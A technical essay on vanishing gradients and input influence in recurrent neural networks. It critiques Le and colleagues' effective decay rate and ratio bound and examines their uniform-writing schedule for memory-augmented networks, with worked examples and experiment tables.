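*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* restates an analysis from Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis, which follows the error signal backwards along every path through the network. A path that goes back $q$ steps multiplies the signal by $q$ slopes and $q$ weights. In a logistic network, if all the weights are below 4 in absolute value, each product of a slope and a weight is below 1 in absolute value, so each path's contribution shrinks geometrically with $q$.

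The sum over paths may not shrink, because a network with $n$ units has $n^{q-1}$ paths between any two units over $q$ steps. Hochreiter's guarantee that the sum shrinks requires every weight to be below $4/n$, or 0.04 in a network of 100 units. But contributions from different paths can have opposite signs and cancel, so the sum is usually well below his bound.

He also argued that larger weights can't solve the problem, because they push units onto the flat parts of the curve. For a logistic unit whose only input is its own previous output of 1, the factor applied to the error signal peaks at 0.22 for a weight of 1.54, and falls to 0.07 for a weight of 4 and 0.0005 for a weight of 10. But this argument depends on the unit having no other input. With a weight of 8, a previous output of 0.5 and a bias of −4, the total input is zero, the slope is 0.25 and the factor is 2. Large weights can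 therefore make gradients explode if other inputs keep the units away from saturation.

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved that if a network stores information by staying close to a stable state, firmly enough to resist noise, the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one goes to zero as the time between them grows. Their result doesn't depend on small weights, so it links vanishing gradients to reliable storage and not, like the norm ceiling, to weak recurrence.

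### The same product in training

Hochreiter and Bengio and colleagues wanted to know why networks fail to learn, whereas $G$ describes a network whose weights are fixed. Writing the two derivatives side by side explains why the same mathematics applies. For a loss $L$ computed from $h_T$ and any weight $\theta$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T} \; \big(J_T \cdots J_{k+1}\big) \; \frac{\partial^+ h_k}{\partial \theta}$$

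$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} = \big(J_T \cdots J_{i+1}\big) \; B_i$$

The symbol $\partial^+ h_k / \partial \theta$ is the direct effect of the weight at step $k$, with the previous state held fixed. Both formulas contain the Jacobian product. If that product is close to zero, the state barely responds to the early input, and the step that read the input adds almost nothing to the weight gradient.

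In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio attributed both difficulties to the number of factors in the product. They proposed reducing it by giving some units longer delays, so information can cross a long interval in fewer updates. If each update keeps 90 percent of an input's influence, 100 updates leave 0.003 percent and 10 updates leave 35 percent. In their tests on sequences of up to 100 steps, networks with more time scales made fewer errors than a network with one.

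Pascanu and colleagues tested a network that read a long stream of symbols in which an A or a B appeared at two points, and had to report the two letters in order. Gradient descent failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, even with clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold. They then changed the product by adding a penalty that discouraged the error signal from shrinking or growing as it moved back through the network. With both the penalty and clipping, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

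The state Jacobians also determine how sensitive the state is to inputs in the forward pass, so when the penalty raises their norms, the state becomes more sensitive to every input along the way, including irrelevant ones. Pascanu and colleagues therefore expected the training error to rise at first, until the network learned to ignore the irrelevant inputs.

### Where the influence and the learning signal differ

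Unlike $G$, the training gradient depends on which hidden units the loss uses, as the previous section showed. It is also a sum over steps. When the long-lag terms vanish, the short-lag terms remain, so the total gradient may look normal and the network may keep learning short dependencies. Hochreiter pointed out that a higher learning rate doesn't help, since it multiplies all the terms equally and leaves the recent ones just as dominant.

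A recurrent network can be hard to train even when an input's influence lasts a long time without growing, because tiny changes to the weights can still alter the hidden state greatly. Zucchet and Orvieto studied a linear unit, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $\lambda$ is the recurrent weight. The influence of one input on a later state is a power of $\lambda$, which never exceeds 1 if $\lambda$ is below 1. But the derivative of the state with respect to $\lambda$ adds up effects from the whole history, and it grows rapidly as $\lambda$ approaches 1. For independent inputs of variance 1, their formula gives this derivative a typical size of 16 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 501 at $\lambda = 0.99$.

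An input's influence on the hidden state still matters after training, when the learning signal no longer does. Designers of echo state networks, for example, choose the recurrent weights at random and never train them. Pascanu and colleagues note that these designs usually keep the largest eigenvalue below 1, so inputs fade exponentially even though no gradient passes back through the recurrence. Gradient clipping, which changes only the size of a training update, and truncated backpropagation, which stops the error signal after a fixed number of steps, do not change an input's influence in a given network.

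### Growth before decay

The ceiling multiplies the worst case at each step, as if every Jacobian stretched the change by the maximum. Often the direction that one step stretches is not the direction that the step before produced. The linear network with

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a spectral norm of about 10. Its powers have a simple form:

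$$U^{n} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5^{n} & 10\,n\,0.5^{\,n-1} \\ 0 & 0.5^{n} \end{pmatrix}$$

The second unit passes ten times its value to the first, and each unit keeps half of its own value. An input that enters through the second unit therefore produces a large response in the first unit, and that response then dies away. The effect of an input that enters through the first unit only halves at each step. The table uses an input weight of 1 in both cases.

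| Lag | $G$, input to second unit | $G$, input to first unit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.03 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 10 billion |

The upper bound is nearly exact at lag 1 but about 50 billion times too high at lag 10. All the influence vanishes even though this matrix is far from meeting the sufficient condition for vanishing.

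Such a matrix is non-normal, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette et al., 2019) separates any recurrent matrix into its eigenvalues and a triangular part that passes signals in one direction through a chain of perpendicular patterns. Two matrices with the same eigenvalues behave alike in the long run, but the triangular part can make their short-run behaviour very different. When every eigenvalue has absolute value 1, any growth from the triangular part is polynomial, not exponential. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) raised to the power 500 has a top-right entry of 500, while $1.1^{500}$ is about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

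Rescaling a hidden unit can remove the temporary growth, and in a linear network it can do so without changing the outputs. If we divide the first unit by 1,000, the entry of 10 becomes 0.01, the spectral norm falls to 0.505 and the growth disappears. A rise at short lags in a measured profile may therefore come from how the hidden units are scaled.

An input's influence can grow temporarily even when all the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix are zero. This happens in a linear chain of 100 units where each unit passes its value to the next and only the first receives input. If each connection has weight 1.05, an input's influence grows 125-fold over 99 steps, then drops to zero when the signal leaves the last unit. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, used such chains as starting weights for nonlinear networks. On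 a copying task with sequences of 500 steps, 46 of the 462 runs that started from a chain reached half the loss of random guessing. None of the 594 runs that started from identity matrices did, and neither did any of the 594 that started from orthogonal matrices. Training could change the matrices afterwards, so the experiment compares starting points and doesn't test networks that remain orthogonal.

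### Recurrence that preserves length

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. All its singular values are 1, and so are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. In a linear network with orthogonal $U$,

$$\lVert U^{T-i} W \rVert = \lVert W \rVert$$

at every lag, in both the spectral and the Frobenius norm. The influence profile is flat, with no decay and no temporary growth. Unitary matrices, which Arjovsky and colleagues used, do the same for vectors of complex numbers.

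Preserving volume in the state space is a weaker requirement than preserving length in every direction. Hochreiter argued that a network keeps the information in its state if its Jacobian has determinant 1, because the update then preserves volume. But a diagonal Jacobian with entries 2 and 0.5 also has determinant 1, and over ten steps it multiplies lengths in one direction by 1,024 and divides lengths in the other by the same factor.

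Orthogonal recurrence no longer preserves the size of a change exactly when the nonlinearity has slopes below 1. The Jacobian of a tanh network with orthogonal $U$ is a diagonal matrix of slopes times a rotation or reflection, so it can shorten a change but never lengthen it. Even if every hidden unit stays at only 0.1 or −0.1, every slope is 0.99, and the influence falls to 61 percent after 50 steps and 0.7 percent after 500. Orthogonal recurrence therefore prevents explosion in a tanh network but only slows vanishing. With the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the slopes are 0 or 1, so a change passes through active units at full strength and is blocked completely by inactive ones.

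Another approach is to design an update whose Jacobian is always close to the identity. Rusch and Mishra (2020), in *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (coRNN)*, built a network from equations for damped, connected oscillators, where each step changes the state only slightly. They proved that the norm of each step's Jacobian exceeds 1 by at most a small amount. In the tightest case they consider, the bound for each step in a sequence of $N$ steps is $1 + 3/N$, so the bound on the whole product stays below $e^3$, or about 20, for any $N$. An upper bound can't rule out decay, so they also estimated, under further assumptions, that a distant step's contribution is small but doesn't keep shrinking with lag. Their network learned the adding task at 5,000 steps, while a tanh network failed at 500.

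Keeping the length of every vector constant also restricts what a network can compute. Kerg and colleagues point out that orthogonal networks recall inputs very well but struggle on tasks that require continued computation over a sequence. Their network keeps the eigenvalues close to absolute value 1 and lets training adjust the triangular part. It learned a nearly orthogonal matrix on pure memory tasks, and on tasks that needed more varied processing it learned a non-normal one and outperformed the orthogonal networks.

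In *HadamRNN*, Foucault, Mamalet and Malgouyres (2025) avoid the effect of the slopes by updating the hidden state linearly with an orthogonal matrix and applying the nonlinearity only to the output. Their recurrent matrix contains only two values, $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and the network still handles the copying task over 1,000 steps. Because the update is linear and orthogonal, the profile is flat and identical for every sequence, so the state stays equally sensitive to relevant and irrelevant inputs.

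## Can one effective decay rate summarise a network's memory?

In a linear network with one hidden unit, each step multiplies an input's influence by the recurrent weight, so that weight determines the shape of the contribution profile. Larger networks have no single weight that does this, and the profile of a 500-input sequence has 500 values. Le and colleagues proposed summarising any profile by a single number, the effective decay rate $\lambda$, and used it to schedule a network's writes to an external memory.

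Their argument starts from a ratio bound. They claimed that for common recurrent networks there is a constant $\lambda_c$ such that

$$G(i-1,T) \le \lambda_c \, G(i,T) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Moving back by one input can therefore multiply the contribution by at most $\lambda_c$. From this they derived their Theorem 1, that some positive number $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(t,T) = \frac{G(T,T)}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda^{T-t}$$

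The left side is the average contribution of the $T$ inputs. The right side is the average of an idealised profile that has the same value for the latest input and is multiplied by $\lambda$ with each step back. Le and colleagues connect $\lambda < 1$ with vanishing gradients and $\lambda > 1$ with possible instability and exploding gradients. They say the LSTM remembers better because its gates bring $\lambda$ closer to 1.

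### The proof

The proof compares the sum of the measured contributions with $F(\lambda) = G(T,T)\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \cdots + \lambda^{T-1})$, which is $T$ times the right side of the theorem.

1. At $\lambda = 0$, only the term for the latest input remains, so $F(0) = G(T,T)$. The other contributions can't be negative, so $F(0)$ is at most the measured sum.
2. Applying the ratio bound $T - t$ times gives $G(t,T) \le \lambda_c^{T-t}\, G(T,T)$. Adding these inequalities over all $t$ shows that the measured sum is at most $F(\lambda_c)$.
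3. $F$ is a polynomial and therefore continuous. By the intermediate value theorem, it takes every value between $F(0)$ and $F(\lambda_c)$, so it equals the measured sum at some $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_c$.

If only the latest input has any influence, the solution is $\lambda = 0$, which the theorem's wording excludes. This gap is harmless.

### A solution for every profile

The proof uses the ratio bound only in step 2, to find a value of $\lambda$ large enough for $F$ to reach the measured sum. The bound is unnecessary, because $F$ strictly increases without limit as $\lambda$ grows whenever $G(T,T)$ is positive and the sequence has at least two inputs. A unique $\lambda$ therefore exists for any list of two or more non-negative numbers that ends in a positive one, even if the numbers are random. The theorem doesn't show that influence decays geometrically, just as a car's average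 speed doesn't show that it travelled at a constant speed.

Here are three profiles for sequences of four inputs:

| Profile, oldest input first | Sum | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 1.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.875, 0, 0, 1 | 1.875 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 1 | 1.875 | 0.5 |

Influence halves with each step back only in the top row. In the middle row, the oldest input has seven times as much influence as in the top row, and the two inputs after it have none. A gated unit could produce this profile by storing the first input, ignoring the next two and losing an eighth of the stored value. In the bottom row, influence increases with age among the first three inputs. Since $\lambda$ depends only on the sum and the latest contribution, we can redistribute a fixed total among the earlier contributions without changing $\lambda$.

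Finding $\lambda$ usually takes a numerical search, but for three inputs there is a formula. If $R$ is the sum of the contributions divided by $G(3,3)$, then

$$\lambda = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{4R - 3}}{2}$$

The three-step tanh network from the earlier sections had contributions of 0.119, 0.375 and 0.378, so $R = 2.31$ and $\lambda = 0.75$. The contribution falls by 1 percent at the first step back and by 68 percent at the next, so a constant loss of 25 percent per step matches neither drop. For long sequences in which $\lambda$ is well below 1, the highest powers of $\lambda$ are negligible, so $\lambda$ is close to $1 - G(T,T)/\sum_t G(t,T)$.

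### Does the ratio bound hold?

$\lambda$ exists without the ratio bound, but a valid bound would still be useful. If $\lambda_c = 0.9$, for example, each input's influence would be at most 90 percent of the next input's.

The bound is correct for the linear network. Every factor in the gradient product is the same matrix $U$, so the extra factor from moving the input one step earlier can be written at the left end, giving $\partial h_T / \partial x_{i-1} = U \, \partial h_T / \partial x_i$. The inequality $\lVert AB \rVert \le \lVert A \rVert \lVert B \rVert$ then gives $\lVert \partial h_T / \partial x_{i-1} \rVert \le \lVert U \rVert \, \lVert \partial h_T / \partial x_i \rVert$, so $\lambda_c = \lVert U \rVert$.

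In a tanh network, the additional factor is stuck in the middle:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_i} = (J_T \cdots J_{i+1}) \, B_i, \qquad \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_{i-1}} = (J_T \cdots J_{i+1}) \, J_i B_{i-1}$$

The two products share the factors in brackets, but one has $J_i B_{i-1}$ where the other has $B_i$. These matrices can point in different directions, and the shared factors may preserve one direction and erase the other. Le and colleagues avoided this difficulty by moving all the slope matrices to the left of $U$. That step is invalid, and it more than doubled $G(1,3)$ in the earlier example.

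Their result is $\lambda_c = B \lVert U \rVert$, where $B$ is an upper bound on the norm of a slope matrix and is at most 1 for tanh. In the three-step network, $\lVert U \rVert = 0.671$, so no contribution should exceed 67.1 percent of the next one. The table compares this limit with the actual ratio when the first two inputs are 1 and 0 and the last varies in size.

| Last input | Claimed limit on $G(2,3)/G(3,3)$ | Actual ratio | $\lambda$ |
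|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2,300 | 54 |

The ratio and $\lambda$ both exceed the limit in every row, although the proof places $\lambda$ between 0 and $\lambda_c$. A large last input saturates the first unit and reduces $G(3,3)$ almost to zero, while the earlier inputs keep nearly all their influence. A larger last input would raise the ratio further, so no finite $\lambda_c$ holds for every input sequence. By Le and colleagues' interpretation, a $\lambda$ of 54 would suggest exploding gradients, but no Jacobian in this network can lengthen a vector.

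We can repair the bound for some tanh networks. Suppose each input has at least as many numbers as the hidden state, and $W$ has full rank. Then $W$ has a right inverse $W^{+}$, a matrix for which $W W^{+}$ is the identity. Writing $D_i$ for the slope matrix at step $i$, we get

$$J_i B_{i-1} = D_i U D_{i-1} W = D_i W \,(W^{+} U D_{i-1} W) = B_i \,(W^{+} U D_{i-1} W)$$

The extra factor is now at the right end, where the norm inequality can separate it. In the spectral norm, this gives $\lambda_c = \lVert W^{+} \rVert \, \lVert U \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert$, which is at least $\lVert U \rVert$ and can be much larger if $W$ amplifies some input directions far more than others. This fix doesn't help a network that reads one pixel at a time into 100 hidden units.

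A ratio bound does hold if we differentiate with respect to earlier hidden states instead of inputs. Since $\partial h_T / \partial h_{i-1} = (\partial h_T / \partial h_i)\, J_i$, moving back one step multiplies the norm by at most $\lVert J_i \rVert$. *CmnRec* (2020), which describes a recommender system with an external memory, uses gradient norms to measure the contributions of both inputs and hidden states. It treats the ratio of two hidden states' contributions as a power of a single number. This power can be a valid upper bound, but the true ratio may be much smaller.

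The ratio bound fails when a memory ignores an input, as it often should. For example, a single memory unit whose gates respond to a separate control signal can store $x_1$ at step 1, then keep its value and block $x_2$ at step 2. The final state is $x_1$, so $G(1,2) = 1$ and $G(2,2) = 0$. The ratio bound would require $\lambda_c \times 0 \ge 1$, which no finite $\lambda_c$ satisfies. Theorem 1 fails too, because its right side is zero for every $\lambda$. Le and colleagues' derivation for the LSTM excludes this case by assuming that the derivative of each state with respect to its own input is nonzero. Logistic gates never close completely, but if the unit admits 0.1 percent of $x_2$ and everything else stays the same, $\lambda_c$ must still be at least 1,000.

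Le's doctoral thesis, *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2019), repeats the derivations and the proof unchanged. Both works list a tighter bound on the memory measure as future research.

### When the bound is above 1

Le and colleagues describe the contribution as decaying when $\lambda_c < 1$ and growing when $\lambda_c > 1$. Where the bound holds, $\lambda_c < 1$ guarantees decay, but $\lambda_c > 1$ only allows growth, because the bound is an upper limit on the contribution.

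Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, illustrate this with linear networks whose recurrent matrix becomes zero when raised to some power. Take

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a two-unit network has the recurrent matrix $U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 100 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$. Its norm is 100, so $\lambda_c = 100$, but $U^2 = 0$ and only the last two inputs can affect the state. If a sequence of 101 inputs enters through the second unit with weight 1, the latest input contributes 1, the one before it contributes 100, and the other 99 contribute nothing. The sum is 101, the same as for a profile of 101 ones, so $\lambda$ is exactly 1. This value indicates ideal memory, although 99 of the 101 inputs no longer affect the state.

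The inputs can also prevent growth. Another of Aicher and colleagues' examples is a network that can stretch small changes but resets its state to zero after certain inputs. Suppose each input independently causes a reset with probability 0.2, and every other step stretches a change by a factor of 1.1. In any one sequence, an input's influence grows by 10 percent per step until a reset removes it. Averaged over many sequences, the influence shrinks by 12 percent per step, since $0.8 \times 1.1 = 0.88$, although it does not decay this way in any single sequence.

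### One number for several rates

The value of $\lambda$ depends on the weights, the input sequence and its length $T$. The dependence on $T$ disappears only if the profile is geometric, and measurements suggest it often isn't.

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (*Input Switched Affine Networks*, 2016) trained a network with 216 hidden units to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The network has no nonlinearity, and each character selects its own recurrent matrix, so each output score is exactly a sum of terms, one for each earlier character. The average size of these terms fell at two exponential rates, quickly over about the first ten characters and more slowly after that. They suspect that the fast rate reflects forgetting within a word and the slow rate forgetting across words. They measured contributions to the output scores, not $G$, but the same mixture of rates can occur in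 the hidden state.

In an invented profile, 90 percent of the influence keeps 0.6 of its value per step and the other 10 percent keeps 0.98. For a sequence of 100 inputs, solving for $\lambda$ gives 0.848.

| Lag | Contribution | $0.848^{\text{lag}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.036 | 0.0003 |

The single rate overestimates the contribution nearly threefold at lag 5 and underestimates it about 140-fold at lag 50. The error is largest for distant inputs, which matter most in a study of long memory. With the same two rates, $\lambda$ is 0.69 for a sequence of 10 inputs and 0.86 for one of 1,000. Values of $\lambda$ from two networks are therefore comparable only if they were measured on sequences of the same length.

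A profile may have no characteristic rate. In *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning*, Livi (2026) studied how training signals weaken as they travel back through gated networks. He gives each hidden unit its own long-run decay rate and treats the network's overall curve as a mixture of exponentials with these rates. If the rates are similar, the curve falls almost exponentially. If training produces a wide enough spread of rates, it falls as a power law, for example in proportion to $1/(k+1)$ at lag $k$. For that example, $\lambda$ is 0.66 with 10 inputs, 0.81 with 100 and 0.87 with 1,000, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the sequence gets longer.

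Livi defines a unit's rate as the average fall in the logarithm of its signal per step, taken in the limit of long lags, so short-lag behaviour does not affect it. For the invented profile above, this gives the slow factor of 0.98. Theorem 1 gives 0.848 because its rate depends on all the influence, including the large part that disappears within a few steps.

### A more careful claim about decay

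Aicher and colleagues needed to know how far back they could stop the error signal in training without biasing the gradient too much. Let $\phi_k$ be the norm of the gradient of the loss at a random step with respect to the hidden state $k$ steps earlier. They assumed that there is a number $\beta$ below 1 and a lag $k_0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_{k+1}] \le \beta \, \mathbb{E}[\phi_k] \quad \text{for all } k \ge k_0$$

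This inequality, unlike the ratio bound, only has to hold on average over the data and beyond some lag. It also uses a gradient with respect to states, so the varying input factor $B_i$ doesn't affect the ratios.

They estimated $\beta$ by averaging $\phi_k$ over a batch of sequences and fitting a straight line to the logarithm of that average. The fit used only the last tenth of a long window, which covered 400 steps for their language models. The estimate is the exponential of the line's slope, although their printed formula has a logarithm in place of the exponential. They also considered using the steepest rise, or the slowest fall, between any two points, but a single noisy pair could determine the estimate.

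Aicher and colleagues found that, with their best weights on two copying tasks and two collections of text, the average gradient norm fell geometrically at long lags. The individual curves were noisy and often rose from one lag to the next. When they trained larger networks without dropout or weight decay, the estimated decay rate was often close to 1 or above it. Most gradient components faded quickly, but a few didn't, and those few determined the norm at long lags. Aicher and colleagues suggested giving less weight to components that barely affect the weight updates, but did not test this.

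They also re-estimated the rate in each pass through the training data. On the copying tasks, gradients vanished quickly at first, and the number of steps worth keeping increased as the networks learned. A decay rate measured early in training therefore may not apply to the finished network.

### What remains usable

$\lambda$ is still valid as a description, since it is the constant factor that would produce the observed total influence, given the influence of the latest input. Averaging the profile over many sequences before solving for $\lambda$ makes it less affected by one saturating input. It's also important to state the sequence length and check that the profile is roughly geometric.

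The geometric ceiling from the previous section also survives, because it starts from the fixed quantity $\lVert W \rVert$ instead of $G(T,T)$. Helfrich and Ye prove a ceiling of this kind for the part of their network that is meant to hold short-term information, using ReLU units and a recurrent matrix of norm below 1. Summing the ceiling over all lags limits the total influence of a sequence:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G(t,T) \le \lVert W \rVert \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} (\gamma \lVert U \rVert)^{k}$$

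For the three-step network, this limit is 2.12, and the measured sums were 0.87 with a last input of 1 and 0.54 with a last input of 2. Unlike the ratio bound, the limit remains valid as the last input grows.

It is safest to report the whole profile, plotted with a logarithmic vertical axis. A geometric profile then appears as a straight line, a mixture of two rates as a line with a bend, and a stored early input as a spike. Dobson and Ragni plotted the contributions to the final state this way, as a curve over the sequence, for a plain network with 200 hidden units trained on the adding task. The contributions were stable over about the last ten inputs and rose sharply for earlier ones, and a single decay factor would have hidden the point where the behaviour changed.

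### Time constants and half-lives

When a profile is close to geometric, we can express $\lambda$ as a number of steps. The half-life is the lag at which influence has fallen to half, and the time constant is the lag at which it has fallen to $1/e$, or about 37 percent:

$$\text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln \lambda}, \qquad \text{time constant} = \frac{1}{-\ln \lambda} \approx \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$$

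| $\lambda$ | Half-life (steps) | Time constant (steps) | $1/(1-\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99.5 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999.5 | 1,000 |

These conversions are valid only when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the profile is geometric. For the invented profile with two rates, $\lambda = 0.848$ gives a half-life of 4.2 steps, but the actual contribution halves in less than two steps at first and takes 34 steps to halve at long lags.

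However, in a long sequence with $\lambda$ well below 1, the approximation $1/(1-\lambda)$ is the total influence of all inputs divided by the influence of the latest one, even if the decay isn't geometric. A value of 10 means that the whole sequence has ten times as much influence as its last input.

Estimates of time constants much longer than the sequence are unreliable. With 100 inputs, the powers of $\lambda$ add up to 95.2 for $\lambda = 0.999$ and to 100 for $\lambda = 1$. A 5 percent error in the measured total influence can therefore change the estimated time constant from 1,000 steps to infinity.

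## What was the decay rate used to decide?

Some recurrent networks can save their hidden state in a small external memory. Le and colleagues introduced the effective decay rate to decide at which steps these networks should do so.

Such a network has a recurrent part, called the controller, and a memory matrix whose rows are called slots. Graves and colleagues introduced the Neural Turing Machine (NTM) in 2014 and its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), in 2016. To find a slot, the controller produces a key vector and compares it with the stored vectors (Azarafrooz, 2022, *Differentiable Neural Computers with Memory Demon*). The best matches get the most weight when the network reads or changes the memory.

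These networks normally read and write at every step, which is slow. In *ARMIN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) trained networks with about 70,000 weights each to classify images one pixel at a time. One pass through the training data took 7 minutes for an LSTM and 48 minutes for a DNC.

With 50 inputs and 4 slots, a network that writes at every step must overwrite most of what it stores. Le and colleagues argued that frequent writing wastes the controller's own memory, since its hidden state already holds the recent inputs.

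### What a schedule of writes keeps

If $D$ writes survive to the end of a sequence of $T$ inputs, they divide the sequence into $D + 1$ stretches. The last stretch is the inputs after the final write, which are still in the hidden state. Each write stores the hidden state at the end of its stretch. That state may also contain traces of older inputs, but the analysis ignores them because an earlier write already covers them.

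Take a stretch of $l$ inputs that ends with a write at step $K$. By the definition of the effective decay rate, its inputs have a total contribution of $G(K,K)\,(1 + \lambda + \cdots + \lambda^{l-1})$. Each stretch has its own $\lambda$ and its own $G(K,K)$. Taking the smallest value of each, and calling the smallest $G(K,K)$ the constant $C$, gives a lower bound on what the average input contributes:

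$$I_\lambda = \frac{C}{T} \big( f(l_1) + f(l_2) + \cdots + f(l_{D+1}) \big), \qquad f(l) = \frac{1 - \lambda^{l}}{1 - \lambda}$$

This is Theorem 2. When $\lambda = 1$, $f(l) = l$. The faulty ratio bound behind Theorem 1 does not affect this result, because a suitable $\lambda$ exists for any stretch whose last input has some influence.

The next step is more doubtful because Le and colleagues compare schedules by treating $C$ and $\lambda$ as fixed, although both depend on where the writes fall. In the three-step tanh network, raising the last input from 1 to 2 made $G(3,3)$ six times smaller. A single write at such an input lowers $C$ and therefore the bound for the whole sequence.

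### Why equal stretches are best

Lengthening a stretch from $l$ to $l + 1$ inputs adds $\lambda^l$ to its value, so each extra input adds less than the one before. If $\lambda = 0.9$ and we move one input from a stretch of 30 to a stretch of 5, the long stretch loses $0.9^{29} \approx 0.05$ and the short one gains $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Moves like this increase the total value until the stretches differ in length by at most one input.

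Le and colleagues prove the same result with calculus. The second derivative of $f$ is

$$f''(l) = -\frac{(\ln \lambda)^2}{1 - \lambda}\, \lambda^{l}$$

which is negative for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so $f$ is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function over several stretches is at most its value at the average length. Theorem 3 follows: the bound is highest when every stretch has length $T/(D+1)$. The resulting schedule is called uniform writing.

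The table gives the bound for 50 inputs and 4 slots, in units of $C$.

| Stretch lengths | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.200 | 0.651 | 0.956 |
| 30, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.195 | 0.519 | 0.913 |
| 46, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.120 | 0.278 | 0.820 |
| 50 (no memory) | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.790 |

A network that wrote at every step and always replaced its oldest slot would end up close to the third row. A DNC can learn to do better by choosing which slots to overwrite.

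The optimal length $T/(D+1)$ does not contain $\lambda$, so using the schedule does not require measuring the decay rate. Equal stretches are still optimal when the decay is not geometric, as long as influence falls with lag, because each extra input then adds less than the one before. For example, the invented profile from the previous section, with one fast and one slow rate, gives 0.315 for equal stretches and 0.295 for the uneven ones in the second row. The argument fails if influence rises over the first few steps, as it can in non-normal networks.

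For $\lambda$ above 1 the function is convex, so equal stretches minimize the bound. Le and colleagues still recommend equal stretches, arguing that a low value prevents influence from exploding. This doesn't follow, because reducing a lower bound on the influence does not limit how large the influence can be.

In practice the network writes to memory every $T/(D+1)$ steps, rounded down, where $T$ is the sequence length and $D$ is the number of memory slots. The sequence length must therefore be known in advance. Deakin University's *learning to remember more with less mental work* (2019), a plain-language account by the same researchers, gives the best interval as the sequence length divided by the memory size. For 50 inputs and 4 slots, that would be 12.5 steps instead of 10, because this formula leaves out the stretch that stays in the hidden state.

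### Copying and reversing

In the first experiments, the network had to read a list of whole numbers from 1 to 10 and output it twice. Le and colleagues trained NTMs and DNCs with 2 to 24 slots and ran each configuration five times. Uniform writing raised accuracy in every configuration. It also cut training time by up to 60 percent for the DNC and 28 percent for the NTM.

More slots did not always help, even though the best value of the bound always rises with the number of slots $D$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and 50 inputs, the best value rises from 0.65 with 4 slots to 0.95 with 24. Le and colleagues suspect that learning to use many slots is hard with limited training, which the bound does not account for.

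They then compared more kinds of network on copying a list and reversing it. Every memory network had 4 slots, and all the networks had between 96,000 and 104,000 parameters. One control was a DNC that wrote at random steps, with a probability of $(D+1)/T$ per step, and its results were averaged over three random schedules. Guessing would get about 10 percent of the numbers right.

| Accuracy (%) | Copy 50 | Copy 100 | Reverse 50 | Reverse 100 |
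|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 15.6 | 12.7 | 49.6 | 26.1 |
| NTM | 40.1 | 11.8 | 61.1 | 20.3 |
| DNC, writing at every step | 68.0 | 44.2 | 65.0 | 54.1 |
| DNC, random writing | 47.6 | 37.0 | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| DNC, uniform writing | 97.7 | 69.3 | 100 | 79.5 |
| DNC, cached uniform writing | 83.8 | 55.7 | 93.3 | 55.4 |

Uniform writing has the highest accuracy in all four columns. Writing less often can't be the whole reason, because a DNC that writes rarely at random times copies worse than the ordinary DNC. The spacing matters too, although three random schedules are a small sample.

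The LSTM's results on the two tasks fit a decaying influence of earlier inputs. In copying 50 numbers, each number is output 50 steps after it is input. In reversing them, the delay ranges from 1 to 99 steps and also averages 50. If influence shrinks by 10 percent per step, it falls to 0.005 of its original size for every number in the copying task, but averages 0.095 in the reversing task, because numbers with short delays keep much of their influence. The LSTM did get far more numbers right when reversing. Le and colleagues also attribute the difference to the larger contributions of recent inputs.

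But equal stretches could help for reasons other than decay. Each slot then holds ten numbers, whereas a stretch of 30 would put three times as many into one vector. If a vector's capacity is limited, equal stretches are the safest choice even without decay. The regular pattern may also be easier to read back. Le and colleagues plotted the memory use of trained networks on the copying task and found that the uniform writer read its slots in step with its writes. The ordinary DNC spread neighbouring inputs over several slots and then read one slot repeatedly.

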